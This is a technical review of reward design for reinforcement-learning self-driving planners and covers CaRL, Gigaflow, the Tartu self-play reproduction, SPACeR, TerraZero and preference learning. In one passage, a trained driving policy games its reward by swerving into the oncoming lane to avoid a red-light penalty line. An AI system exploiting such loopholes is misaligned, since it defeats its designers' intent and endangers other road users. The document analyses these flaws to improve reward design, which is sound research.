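PDM-Lite has an advantage because it receives information from the benchmark about which hazard is coming. The Think2Drive figure comes from a reimplementation because Think2Drive's developers have not released their code. We also can't attribute CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach to the reward alone, because CaRL learned from 30 times as much data and had a wider view of the road.

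*PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that its planner, trained by imitation, has since scored 74.7 on this benchmark, above both CaRL and PDM-Lite. An independent comparison, *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025), found the two learned planners almost level across four sets of routes, at 74.4 for CaRL and 75.1 for PlanT 2.0. CaRL had the best infraction score of the eight planners but completed less of its routes than PlanT 2.0, 84.7 per cent against 97.1.

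On individual traffic scenarios, CaRL's score fell to 42.8, compared with 53.0 for PlanT 2.0. In one type of left turn at traffic lights, it committed no infractions but completed only 18 per cent of the route. Atasever and colleagues don't give the cause. The car may have stopped, or it may have taken a wrong turn, which is one of CaRL's known failures. CaRL had also trained on only seven types of scenario.

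### The shrinking price of a crash

Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway along its route with one that stays parked. Under the CaRL reward, the crashing car earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and the parked car earns 0, so crashing scores higher, as it does under most of the older rewards they examined. On a 1 km route, any crash after the first 10 metres of good driving scores higher than staying parked.

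The terminal penalty is small because a large one would penalize an untrained car for setting off. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from ending the episode. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive without resets, gives the usual update rule, in which the value of a collision step is that step's reward alone and everything afterwards counts as zero. A car that crashes therefore loses the reward for the remaining route plus 1 point, and this loss shrinks as the car approaches its destination.

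Discounting changes the amounts considerably. For a car driving at 10 metres per second on a 1 km route, a crash costs:

| Distance left | Without discounting | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 101 | 11.0 |
| 500 m | 51 | 10.9 |
| 100 m | 11 | 7.3 |
| 10 m | 2 | 2.0 |

With discounting, the agent loses about 11 points for an infraction during most of the drive, and the loss drops only in the last few hundred metres. The agent still loses less than a fifth as many points for hitting a pedestrian 10 metres from the destination as for hitting the same pedestrian halfway there, although the harm is identical.

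The third design principle suggests a reply. A drive without infractions gets the highest return, so a policy that can complete one gains nothing by trading a crash for distance. The exchange rate would then matter only where the risk can't be reduced to zero. Without discounting, this is a good reply for any danger the car can avoid by waiting, because a wait of less than 90 seconds doesn't reduce the return.

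The discount factor used in training weakens the reply, because it makes waiting expensive. Suppose the car has a long way to go at 10 metres per second, so that the rest of the drive is worth about 10 points. Waiting one second shrinks this to 9.04. Going at once with a crash risk q is worth 10 − 11q, which is higher if q is below 9 per cent. The same calculation for longer waits gives:

| Wait that would remove the risk | Largest crash risk worth taking to avoid the wait |
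|---|---|
| 1 second | 9% |
| 5 seconds | 36% |
| 10 seconds | 58% |

These results describe the training objective, not how CaRL was measured to drive. They show that a risky policy can have a higher discounted reward than an available safe one, so the policy that maximises the discounted reward may not have the best benchmark score.

On real roads, some risk remains however long the car waits. Sensors miss things, people step out from behind vans, and other drivers run red lights. Even in CARLA, one of CaRL's two most common failures was a collision with a car that had run a red light. A real car has to set its speed and following distance to allow for such events, and those settings depend on the exchange rate.

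The undiscounted reward gives poor guidance here too. If a car is halfway along its route and can continue only through a dangerous junction, attempting it scores higher than stopping for good unless the chance of a crash exceeds 98 per cent. The terminal penalty on a 1 km route would have to rise from 1 point to about 80 million to make driving worthwhile only for a car that averages at least 800,000 km per collision. With a penalty that large, the car would again never learn to move.

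### The survival bonus in nuPlan

Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward for nuPlan, where every scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. Once it had finished, the car had no more reward to lose, and training produced aggressive driving. They reduced the original reward to 40 per cent of its value and added 0.4 points for every step without a terminal event. A car that completes all 150 steps of a scene without one earns 60 points for doing so, plus up to 40 for progress.

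With 500 million samples, this version scored 91.3 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted. The best earlier purely learned planner had scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, still scored higher, at 92.8 and 92.1.

The survival bonus also reverses the result of the crash test. A car that crashes halfway through the scene, after covering half its route, earns 49.6 points, while a parked car that nobody hits earns 60. The standard is still lenient, because a car with a 79 per cent chance of crashing halfway would earn as much on average by driving as by staying parked.

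A second nuPlan version went back to adding terms. It weighted progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, as nuPlan's own score does, and raised the results to 93.9 and 93.1. It was also trained on twice as many samples, so the gain doesn't show that adding is better than multiplying. A parked car can collect 11 of every 16 points under this reward, and preliminary runs in CARLA did worse for this reason. In nuPlan it is hard for the car to settle on not driving, because it starts each scene at the human driver's speed. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this version only for maximizing nuPlan scores.

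### DriveZero's reward without a progress term

The planner in *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's September 2026 report, keeps CaRL's multiplication and termination but drops the reward for each metre of progress. This planner, which Xiaomi calls the teacher because a camera-based system later learns from it, receives

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆/110)

Here h is −1 for a collision and −2, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road. Either event ends the episode and sets d to 1, which cancels the other rewards for that step. The car gains g = 0.5 the first time it comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six scores q run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, distance from the centreline, kerbs, comfort, time-to-collision and speeding. An episode has 110 steps at five steps per second, so perfect scores throughout add up to 1 point.

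A car that stops safely in its lane could therefore earn about 1 point, compared with 1.5 for a clean drive that reaches the goal. A car that crashes halfway earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Driving and stopping have equal value at a crash risk of 25 per cent, or about 17 per cent with the discount factor of 0.99 if the car reaches the goal at the end of the episode. These thresholds are much stricter than those of either CaRL version, but still far from a human standard. Even late in the episode, a car that crashes loses at least 1 point out of a possible 1.5.

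The goal bonus provides the incentive to move, and it was enough in training. The planner scored 96.3 out of 100 for progress on the most widely used nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. Its overall scores on those scenes were also higher than those of both versions of CaRL, whether traffic was replayed or reactive. As in CaRL's nuPlan runs, the cars started from recorded driving situations, so the result doesn't show that the reward would get a car moving from a standstill.

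Neither team penalized red-light violations in its main nuPlan reward. The benchmark doesn't count them, and a reward designed to have the same best policy as a benchmark has the same omissions. Jaeger and colleagues also found that noisy labels made the violations hard to judge. Xiaomi added a red-light objective in a separate, smaller training set-up. This cut violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes where the human driver had complied, but lowered all six nuPlan scores by between 1.2 and 3.1 points.

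### Other changes to the design

Later designers have mostly changed how the reward handles infractions. *Beyond Policy Support* scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds and gives a chunk −5 if it contains a collision or takes the car more than half a metre off the road. The car then loses the progress it made earlier in that chunk and any later reward, but keeps what it earned in previous chunks. *CRAFT* (2026), which borrows CaRL's progress, route and safety terms, penalises a first collision more at higher speeds, so braking before an unavoidable impact is worthwhile. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a car where it committed the infraction instead of removing it, so the other cars have to avoid it.

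Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, changed both the multiplication and the discounting. They kept progress as the basis of the reward for driving but added the other criteria separately, so that violating one does not reduce the reward for meeting another. They also made penalties milder during the first 2 per cent of training so that the car would not settle into standing still. To prevent hasty driving, they set the discount factor to 1. This fits the calculation above, because waiting then no longer reduces the reward for the rest of the route.

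Steinecker and colleagues' policy drove two real vehicles for 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. The simulator contained no moving traffic, so the policy never had to decide whether to wait for another driver. They report that the car still approached one construction barrier rather hastily. They did not compare discount factors.

Some teams still prefer a reward with many terms. *SceneFactory* (2026) sums ten, including 45 points for reaching the goal, a deduction of 6 for a collision and a penalty for driving below 1 metre per second. The speed penalty discourages the car from learning to stop and wait, but it also penalizes a car that stops for a pedestrian.

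## Reward design in large-scale self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive the other cars, so the surrounding traffic maximises the reward too. A flaw in the reward therefore changes both how the policy drives and what it learns to expect from other cars.

If the reward in self-play has no penalty for cutting in closely, cars learn to cut in. They also learn to brake for other cars that do, because the car behind loses points in a collision too. Cutting in then rarely causes a crash during training, so even a large collision penalty does little to discourage it. On a real road, the driver behind may be looking at a phone and not brake in time.

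Pure self-play can also produce driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with people, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. If every simulated car ran the same policy and gave way to traffic from the left, for example, none would crash, and the reward would give them no incentive to give way to the right instead.

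### Gigaflow's randomised weights

Gigaflow is the simulator and training system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple. It fills each map with up to 150 road users, all driven by one network, and sends them to random destinations. These are the main reward terms, where w is a weight that differs from car to car:

| Event | Reward | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | – |
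| Collision at v metres per second | −(w + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | −w | 0 to 0.1 |
| Moving along the lane above 2.5 m/s, per second | +0.0025 | – |

Smaller terms cover lane position, heading, reversing and time.

The simulator draws each car's reward weights at random at the start of each episode and gives them to the policy as an input. This method, called reward conditioning, trains a single network to drive under many rewards. Some cars become cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives a car's own weights but not those of the cars around it, so it has to handle any of these driving styles.

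At 10 metres per second, a car with the highest collision weight loses 4 points in a crash, equal to the reward for four waypoints. A car with a weight of zero loses 1 point. Intermediate waypoints are 20 to 200 metres apart, so even the most cautious driver's crash penalty equals the reward for only 80 to 800 metres of route, not counting any later reward it loses by crashing. Gigaflow deliberately includes drivers that lose only one waypoint's reward in a crash, to make the traffic less predictable, though most designers would regard such a small penalty as a mistake.

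Each car was trained to maximize only its own reward, which is the egoistic setting of social value orientation. Cars still learned to take turns at merges and to clear occasional gridlocks, probably because a car that forces its way in risks a collision or a jam that delays it too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the reward for moving produced policies better at avoiding gridlock. They also switched off the small penalty for elapsed time whenever a car was stationary, to encourage waiting at junctions.

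Discounting penalizes waiting at red lights. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, which gives a horizon of about five minutes, compared with 10 seconds for CaRL. Suppose a car is about to collect 4 points from goals beyond a light. Waiting 10 seconds lowers their discounted value by 0.13 points, and waiting a minute lowers it by 0.73. A car with a red-light weight of 0.5 would wait at the 10-second light but run the one-minute light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this by limiting red lights in training to 10 seconds, without changing the reward. They report that the policy still waits at the longer lights in the benchmarks, and they attribute this to the policy reacting only to the current situation.

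Random weights don't produce every kind of bad driver, so the team also made up to 5 per cent of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The team left these cars' drives out of the training data so that the policy learns to handle such behaviour without imitating it.

To find out which weights matter most, the team ran the trained policy with 200 random sets of weights and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal. The collision weight was not among the six most influential settings. This makes sense if most traffic situations offer a safe path that adds little time, because cautious and reckless drivers would then both take it.

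### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of training took under ten days on eight graphics processors, at a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, or about $8,000 in all. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy on three benchmarks, without further training on any of them:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
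| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, has no overall score, so the team devised one from progress, collisions and road departures. The policy had trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA maps, so the CARLA roads were not entirely new to it.

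The team reviewed every collision in the two benchmarks based on real recordings. Of the 187 collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenes, they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulator-controlled car drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with the two cars already touching. They attributed all 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes to faulty data, pedestrians who could not react, or other cars running red lights.

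Gigaflow's best-known result comes from a separate test in its own simulator, where cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (any collision or departure from the road). For comparison, the team cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco.

The test conditions were much easier than in training. Copies of the policy drove all 50 cars on each map, every copy had the highest collision weight, and none had the induced lapses of attention. The team removed the random errors in how cars responded to the controls and let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three. It also added a safety margin by making vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side. The result shows that cautious copies can share a road almost indefinitely, but it is little evidence of how often the policy would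 crash among people.

It also shows that a policy can be much safer than its reward implies. The penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second equals the reward for four waypoints, yet these cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Since all the other cars drove predictably, avoiding a crash hardly ever meant giving up progress.

### The Tartu reproduction

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used the PufferDrive simulator and a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. A car gains 0.25 points for each waypoint. It loses w(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle or the road border, and up to 1 point for crossing a stop line on red. The collision, border and red-light weights range from 0 to 1, and the policy receives them as inputs.

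At the highest weight, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, as much as the car earns from eight waypoints. Waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so earning 2 points takes about 40 seconds of driving. The crash also ends the car's episode, so the car loses about one more point for every further 20 seconds it would have driven. With a weight of 0.1, the same collision subtracts 0.2 points, less than the car earns from one waypoint, and the car keeps driving.

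The random weights produced different drivers. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include one. The other car's weight made little difference, so a careful driver had only a limited ability to avoid a careless one. The weight for leaving the road mattered only up to about 0.25. Above that, all cars avoided the edge equally well, so most of the range added no variety in this respect.

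The team trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. The better driver was a Transformer, which learned from 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. For testing, the team set the penalty weights to their maximum. On CARLA the results were far below Gigaflow's:

| CARLA routes | Driving score, Tartu | Driving score, Gigaflow | Route completed, Tartu | Route completed, Gigaflow |
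|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test routes | 29 | 93 | 84% | 97% |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 80% | 99% |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 67% | 99% |

The Tartu policy hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did. It lost most of its points by running red lights and stop signs, taking wrong turns, or getting stuck. But on Waymax it collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow.

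### Red lights, stop signs and right of way

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The policy had learned the rule in their training simulator, which penalises a car for touching the line on red. CARLA, where the policy was tested, instead penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

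The other 16 per cent or so were reward hacking. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction but not the oncoming lane. The car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the line and passed the light without a penalty.

The penalty for crossing the line on red is up to 1 point, about what the car earns from waypoints in 20 seconds. A red light in training lasts at most 10 seconds, so waiting is usually better than crossing. Driving round the line is better still, because the car avoids both the penalty and the wait and gives up only some of its reward for lane position and heading. A heavier red-light penalty would make no difference, because a car that drives round the line never incurs it. Sisask and colleagues propose penalising a car for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane it came from. They believe Gigaflow modelled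 its lights much as they did, and they have no explanation for why its policy rarely ran them.

They also reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. The reward had no term for stop signs because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu.

- In 62 per cent, the car did not stop, but there was nobody it needed to give way to.
- In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
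- In 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had learned most of the purpose of a stop sign from the collision penalty alone, but not the legal duty to stop on an empty road. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the designers wanted, but the 14 per cent are a safety problem under any reading of the law.

The team then staged situations on the Tartu map to see which other traffic rules the car had learned without a reward. In 128 tests, the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, and it changed lanes in time in all but one. However, it often changed lanes late, moving over for left turns only one to three seconds beforehand.

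The policy did not learn right of way. In 63 tests, a car on a main road and a car on a side road approached the same junction or roundabout on course to collide. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, even though it had priority. When the team hid the give-way lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one test. The reward penalises collisions equally whoever has priority, so any convention that both cars share earns as much reward as following the law. A human driver who waits on the side road, as the law requires, may meet a car on the main road that is waiting too.

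The car treated pedestrians just as inconsistently. It stopped for 39 per cent of people waiting at a crossing. When someone was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind the person in 71 per cent and drove in front of them in 15 per cent. Pedestrians in training followed fixed paths, so the policy could not learn how a real person reacts to a car that keeps moving.

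Some of these rules are hard to turn into a reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way at a line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human driving.

### Overfitting to familiar traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests whether more training would help a policy cope with unfamiliar drivers. Its test suite, BehaviorBench, puts a trained policy among several kinds of traffic, including copies of itself and cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front.

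The team trained policies with two rewards that had fixed weights:

| Term | Simple reward | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +1 |
| Collision at 10 m/s | −1.5 | −4 |
| Leaving the road | −0.5 | −3 |
| Comfort, lane position, heading, speed, reversing and time | None | Included |

Each policy trained for 100 billion agent steps, where a step is one decision by one car. The team tested versions saved during training on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings and counted only collisions that were the policy's fault.

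With the simple reward, at-fault collisions were close to zero against familiar traffic throughout training. They were about ten times as frequent against IDM traffic, and further training did not steadily reduce them. The composite reward showed the same pattern with a larger gap, even though it penalised a collision at 10 metres per second more than twice as heavily. A bigger collision penalty therefore does not fix overfitting to the training traffic, because the policy is never penalised for relying on other cars if they always brake in time.

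The paper doesn't explain why the gap was larger with the composite reward. Rewards for smooth, centred driving may make the training traffic more uniform and so expose the policy to fewer awkward situations, but the two rewards differ in too many ways to tell whether this caused the larger gap.

Overall scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the collision rates. On the busy scenes, the policy trained on the simple reward scored 59.5 among copies of itself and 46.7 in IDM traffic. But two rule-based planners, which could not have overfit to the copies, also scored higher among them than in IDM traffic. One scored 29.1 among the copies and 24.0 in IDM traffic, so part of the policy's higher score seems to come from the copies being easier to drive among.

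In nuPlan, a policy trained on the simple reward scored only 39.2 out of 100 for comfort and 67.2 overall, while a rule-based planner scored 92.1 overall. Leaving out comfort makes the reward easier to specify, but the car then brakes and steers harshly.

### What reward conditioning costs

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes Gigaflow's reward conditioning as a highly effective response to this kind of overfitting, but notes that it needs a very large amount of training and that designers must choose a range for each reward weight instead of a single value. A range of 2 to 3 for the collision weight would probably produce much more uniform traffic than a range of 0 to 3.

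The Tartu results suggest that conditioning isn't enough by itself. Those policies also had randomised reward weights, but Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In 14 per cent of the 56 failures they reviewed on Waymax, the policy's car hit a vehicle that had braked. Their networks were much smaller than Gigaflow's and had far less training, so conditioning may work better at a larger scale.

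A designer also has to choose the reward weights for the final car, and a policy labelled "cautious" may not be safer. BehaviorBench includes normal and cautious versions of one conditioned policy. Both have a collision weight of 3, but the cautious version must reach its goal at a lower speed and has stronger comfort and lane-keeping terms. In IDM traffic, it crashed slightly more often. BehaviorBench suggests that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke unsafe situations.

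### Staying close to human driving

Another remedy is to give the policy a reason to drive as people do. *SPACeR* starts with a model trained on recorded human driving, which gives a probability for each of 200 short movements a vehicle could make next. The team then trains a much smaller policy through self-play and uses the human model in two ways. The first is a reward for human-like actions:

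r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s)

Here π_ref(a | s) is the probability the human model gives to action a in situation s, and r_task covers goals, collisions and leaving the road. The second is a penalty in the training objective on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities π differ from the human model's:

D = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

The human-likeness reward and the KL divergence can favour different behaviour. Suppose that 60 per cent of human drivers go straight on at a junction and 40 per cent turn. Going straight earns a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51, and turning earns log 0.4 = −0.92. A policy that always goes straight averages −0.51, while one that copies the human mixture averages −0.67, so the reward favours the less human policy. Minimising the KL divergence favours the mixture, because the divergence is 0 for the mixture and 0.51 for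 always going straight.

The experiments fit this calculation. The team measured realism on Waymo's challenge for simulated traffic, which compares simulated drives with recorded ones:

| Training objective | Realism | Distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Task reward and human-likeness reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Task reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
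| Collision and off-road penalties and KL penalty, no goal reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty, and the human-likeness reward did not help. With the KL penalty in place, the team could also remove the reward for reaching the goal, which encourages cars to accelerate unnaturally. Without a goal reward, the designer no longer has to decide how to weigh reaching goals against avoiding collisions. The designer still has to choose a weight for the KL penalty, which sets how much additional collision risk the policy may accept to drive like a person.

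Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), an earlier method, also uses a KL penalty, but its human model is a small network that observes only what one car can, whereas SPACeR's model observes the whole scene. In the SPACeR team's comparison, HR-PPO raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716, while SPACeR reached 0.741.

This approach requires human data and a model trained on it. The model need not be very good, since one with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. But a policy that stays close to human driving also reproduces human faults, such as following too closely on motorways. The realism score has the same weakness because it also measures closeness to human driving. In one of the SPACeR team's examples, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the simulated car went straight on without leaving the road. The score for staying within the map fell, although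 going straight was a reasonable choice.

### More varied traffic without human drivers

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds variety to the simulated world instead. Its reward follows Gigaflow's, with random weights that the policy receives as inputs. The main addition is road users that don't maximise the reward, so a policy can't learn to rely on all other road users behaving as it does. Some cars follow default, assertive or cautious versions of IDM, and others use a rule-based planner. The roads also contain parked and crashed vehicles, construction zones, and pedestrians who cross away from marked crossings.

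TerraZero takes road layouts from real maps but uses no recorded human driving. Its planner trained on 16 GPUs and scored 94.2 in nuPlan with reactive traffic, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8 and almost level with Xiaomi's later DriveZero. Its lead over earlier planners was much larger on InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes modified to include construction zones, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes. TerraZero scored 70.9 there, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for the simple-reward policy from BehaviorBench.

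Wu and colleagues attribute the InterPlan result to their generated scenes, which resemble the ones in the test. This seems likely, but the resemblance also makes InterPlan less of a test of unfamiliar situations for TerraZero than for most other planners. The comparison with Gigaflow doesn't isolate the effect of the traffic either, because TerraZero trained on nuPlan's own road maps and Gigaflow trained on altered CARLA maps.

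They also trained a separate policy to simulate traffic and compared it with the methods that use human data. In this table, the distance is for the closest of 32 simulated versions of each scene:

| Method | Human driving data | Realism | Distance from the recorded path | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with task reward | No | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| HR-PPO | Yes | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 4.4% | 5.3% |
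| SPACeR | Yes | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| TerraZero | No | 0.740 | 6.1 m | 0.6% | 3.7% |

For vehicles, TerraZero matched SPACeR's realism with about a sixth as many collisions. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR was more realistic, scoring 0.729 to TerraZero's 0.688. Pedestrians follow fewer explicit rules than drivers, so a hand-written reward may capture less of their behaviour.

TerraZero's lower collision rate may be due as much to scale as to the simulated world. Its traffic policy has about 6.7 million parameters and was trained on 32 GPUs, while SPACeR's has about 65,000 and was trained on one. Developers also have to program every kind of road user in TerraZero, and the policy may still overfit to the absence of any they leave out.

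Reward conditioning gave TerraZero another advantage in the planner tests because it let Wu and colleagues set the policy's reward weights separately for nuPlan and InterPlan without retraining it. This is a legitimate use of a conditioned policy, but it allows the driving style to be adapted to each benchmark. A car on the road would need one setting, or a rule for changing it, that works without advance knowledge of the situations the car will face.

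## Rewards learned from demonstrations and human preferences

Designers can estimate a reward from evidence about what people want, instead of choosing every weight themselves. The evidence may be recordings of people driving, choices between pairs of drives, or ratings of planned paths. Designers can use it to set everyday trade-offs, such as speed against comfort, but it contains very little information about how heavily to penalise a crash.

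### Inferring a reward from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which observed drives are optimal or nearly optimal. A planner can then apply that reward to new situations, whereas the KL penalty in self-play only keeps a policy close to human driving.

Many reward functions fit the same recorded driving, so recordings alone can't identify a single one. A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it gives every drive the same return and so makes every drive optimal. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding potential-based shaping also doesn't change which drive is best.

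The maximum entropy method narrows the choice by assuming that drivers usually, but not always, pick drives with high returns. The return of a drive ζ is θ·f(ζ), where f lists measured features such as speed and jerk, and θ holds their weights. The probability that a driver chooses ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′))

where the sum covers all the drives that were possible in that situation. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Among all the probability distributions with the same average features as the recordings, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond those averages.

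Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow lorry ten times, overtakes eight times, follows once and brakes hard once. A zero reward makes the three options equally likely, so the probability of this exact sequence is 1 in 59,049. If the reward for overtaking is 2.08 points higher than for the other two, the probabilities are 80 per cent for overtaking and 10 per cent for each of the others. The probability of the sequence rises to about 1 in 600, so the zero reward is now a poor fit.

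The method also determines the size of the weights, but that size partly reflects how consistent the driver is. A driver who overtook 98 times out of 100 would get a larger gap between the options without necessarily caring more about the time saved.

### Highway drivers and their weights

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applied the method to recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US 101. The recordings contain nearly 3,000 vehicles. For each five-second situation, a program generated up to 33 candidate paths by combining 11 final speeds with staying in the lane or moving left or right. A simulation then estimated how the surrounding vehicles would react to each path.

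The reward had eight features:

- speed
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk
- closeness to the vehicle in front and to the one behind, each calculated as e to the power of minus the time headway
- collisions
- the total braking that the car forces on others

The team scaled the features to between 0 and 1 and learned separate weights for each driver, except for the collision weight, which they fixed at −10. They chose −10 because it predicted the drivers' paths better than a learned value, so it isn't an estimate of how bad a crash is. With this weight, a candidate with the highest collision score is about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise identical candidate without a collision.

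Error was the distance between the driver's actual final position and the nearest endpoint among the three most probable candidates. Personal weights gave smaller errors than one shared set, and both did better than standard traffic models. Predicting other drivers' reactions and accounting for the braking forced on them also improved accuracy.

Errors rose only slightly on test situations, which Huang, Wu and Lv take as a sign of robustness. However, they cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of recording into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap heavily. They then randomly assigned 35 pieces to training and 15 to testing, so most of the test material was probably in the training set too. The small rise in errors is therefore weak evidence that the weights would suit the same driver on another day.

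In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) learned a collision weight. They used seven features and 10,564 training examples from Waymo's recordings of city traffic, and their planner chose paths closer to the recorded ones than the baselines did. They used only the drives of the self-driving car that made the recordings as demonstrations, because those drives contained no aggressive or unsafe behaviour.

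That choice keeps bad habits out of the reward, but it leaves almost no evidence of how heavily to penalize a crash. Suppose every situation offers ten candidate paths that are equally good, except that one ends in a collision, and no driver chooses that one. A more negative collision weight always fits slightly better, so no finite value fits best. After 10,000 such situations, a weight of −20 makes the recorded choices only about 5 per cent more probable than a weight of −10 does. The data provide almost no basis for choosing between −20 and −72 million. The learned weight then depends mostly on technical settings, such as how long training runs and how strongly it discourages large weights.

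### Turning choices between drives into a reward

People can also compare drives that they would never perform themselves. *The Ethical Decision Head* describes the usual procedure, in which annotators watch two drives and choose one, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) asks them which is more ethically appropriate. The Bradley–Terry model then converts returns into the probability of each choice:

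P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The return R is the sum of the learned rewards over a drive. If two drives have equal returns, the model predicts that annotators are equally likely to choose either one. The predicted probability of choosing the drive with the higher return is 73 per cent when the returns differ by 1 point and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the reward to make the annotators' actual choices more probable.

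Suppose drive A passes a cyclist at once with 0.5 metres to spare, while drive B waits four seconds and passes with 1.5 metres to spare. The current reward gives 2 points per metre of clearance and deducts 0.25 per second of delay:

- Drive A: 2 × 0.5 = 1
- Drive B: 2 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4 = 2

The model predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose B. If 90 per cent do, the difference in returns should be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points instead of 1. We could get this difference by raising the value of clearance to 3.2 points per metre, or by raising it to 2.6 and lowering the deduction to 0.1 points per second.

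A second comparison can settle this. Suppose two drives have the same clearance but one is four seconds faster, and 73 per cent of people choose the faster one. Each second of delay then subtracts 0.25 points. Combined with the first comparison, this means each metre of clearance adds 3.2 points, so people would wait about 13 seconds for an extra metre.

When people choose between pairs of drives, the reward learned from their choices depends on the question they are asked. Someone may find one drive more ethical but prefer to ride in the other. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that the results depend on how informative the pairs are and how well the choices reflect real preferences.

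Some "preference" data involves no people. The survey describes a system in which a vision-language model makes the choices. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels paths as desirable or undesirable using a score that combines similarity to a recorded drive with NAVSIM's rules for collisions, progress and comfort. Any omission in those rules carries over into the labels.

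### Choosing which drives to compare

Asking people to compare random pairs of drives wastes much of their time because many of the answers are predictable. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead generated pairs of simulated drives for which either answer would rule out many of the reward weights that were still plausible. In the cyclist example, a pair that differs only in delay is useful once the effects of clearance and delay have become hard to separate. A pair in which one drive is both slower and closer to the cyclist would add very little.

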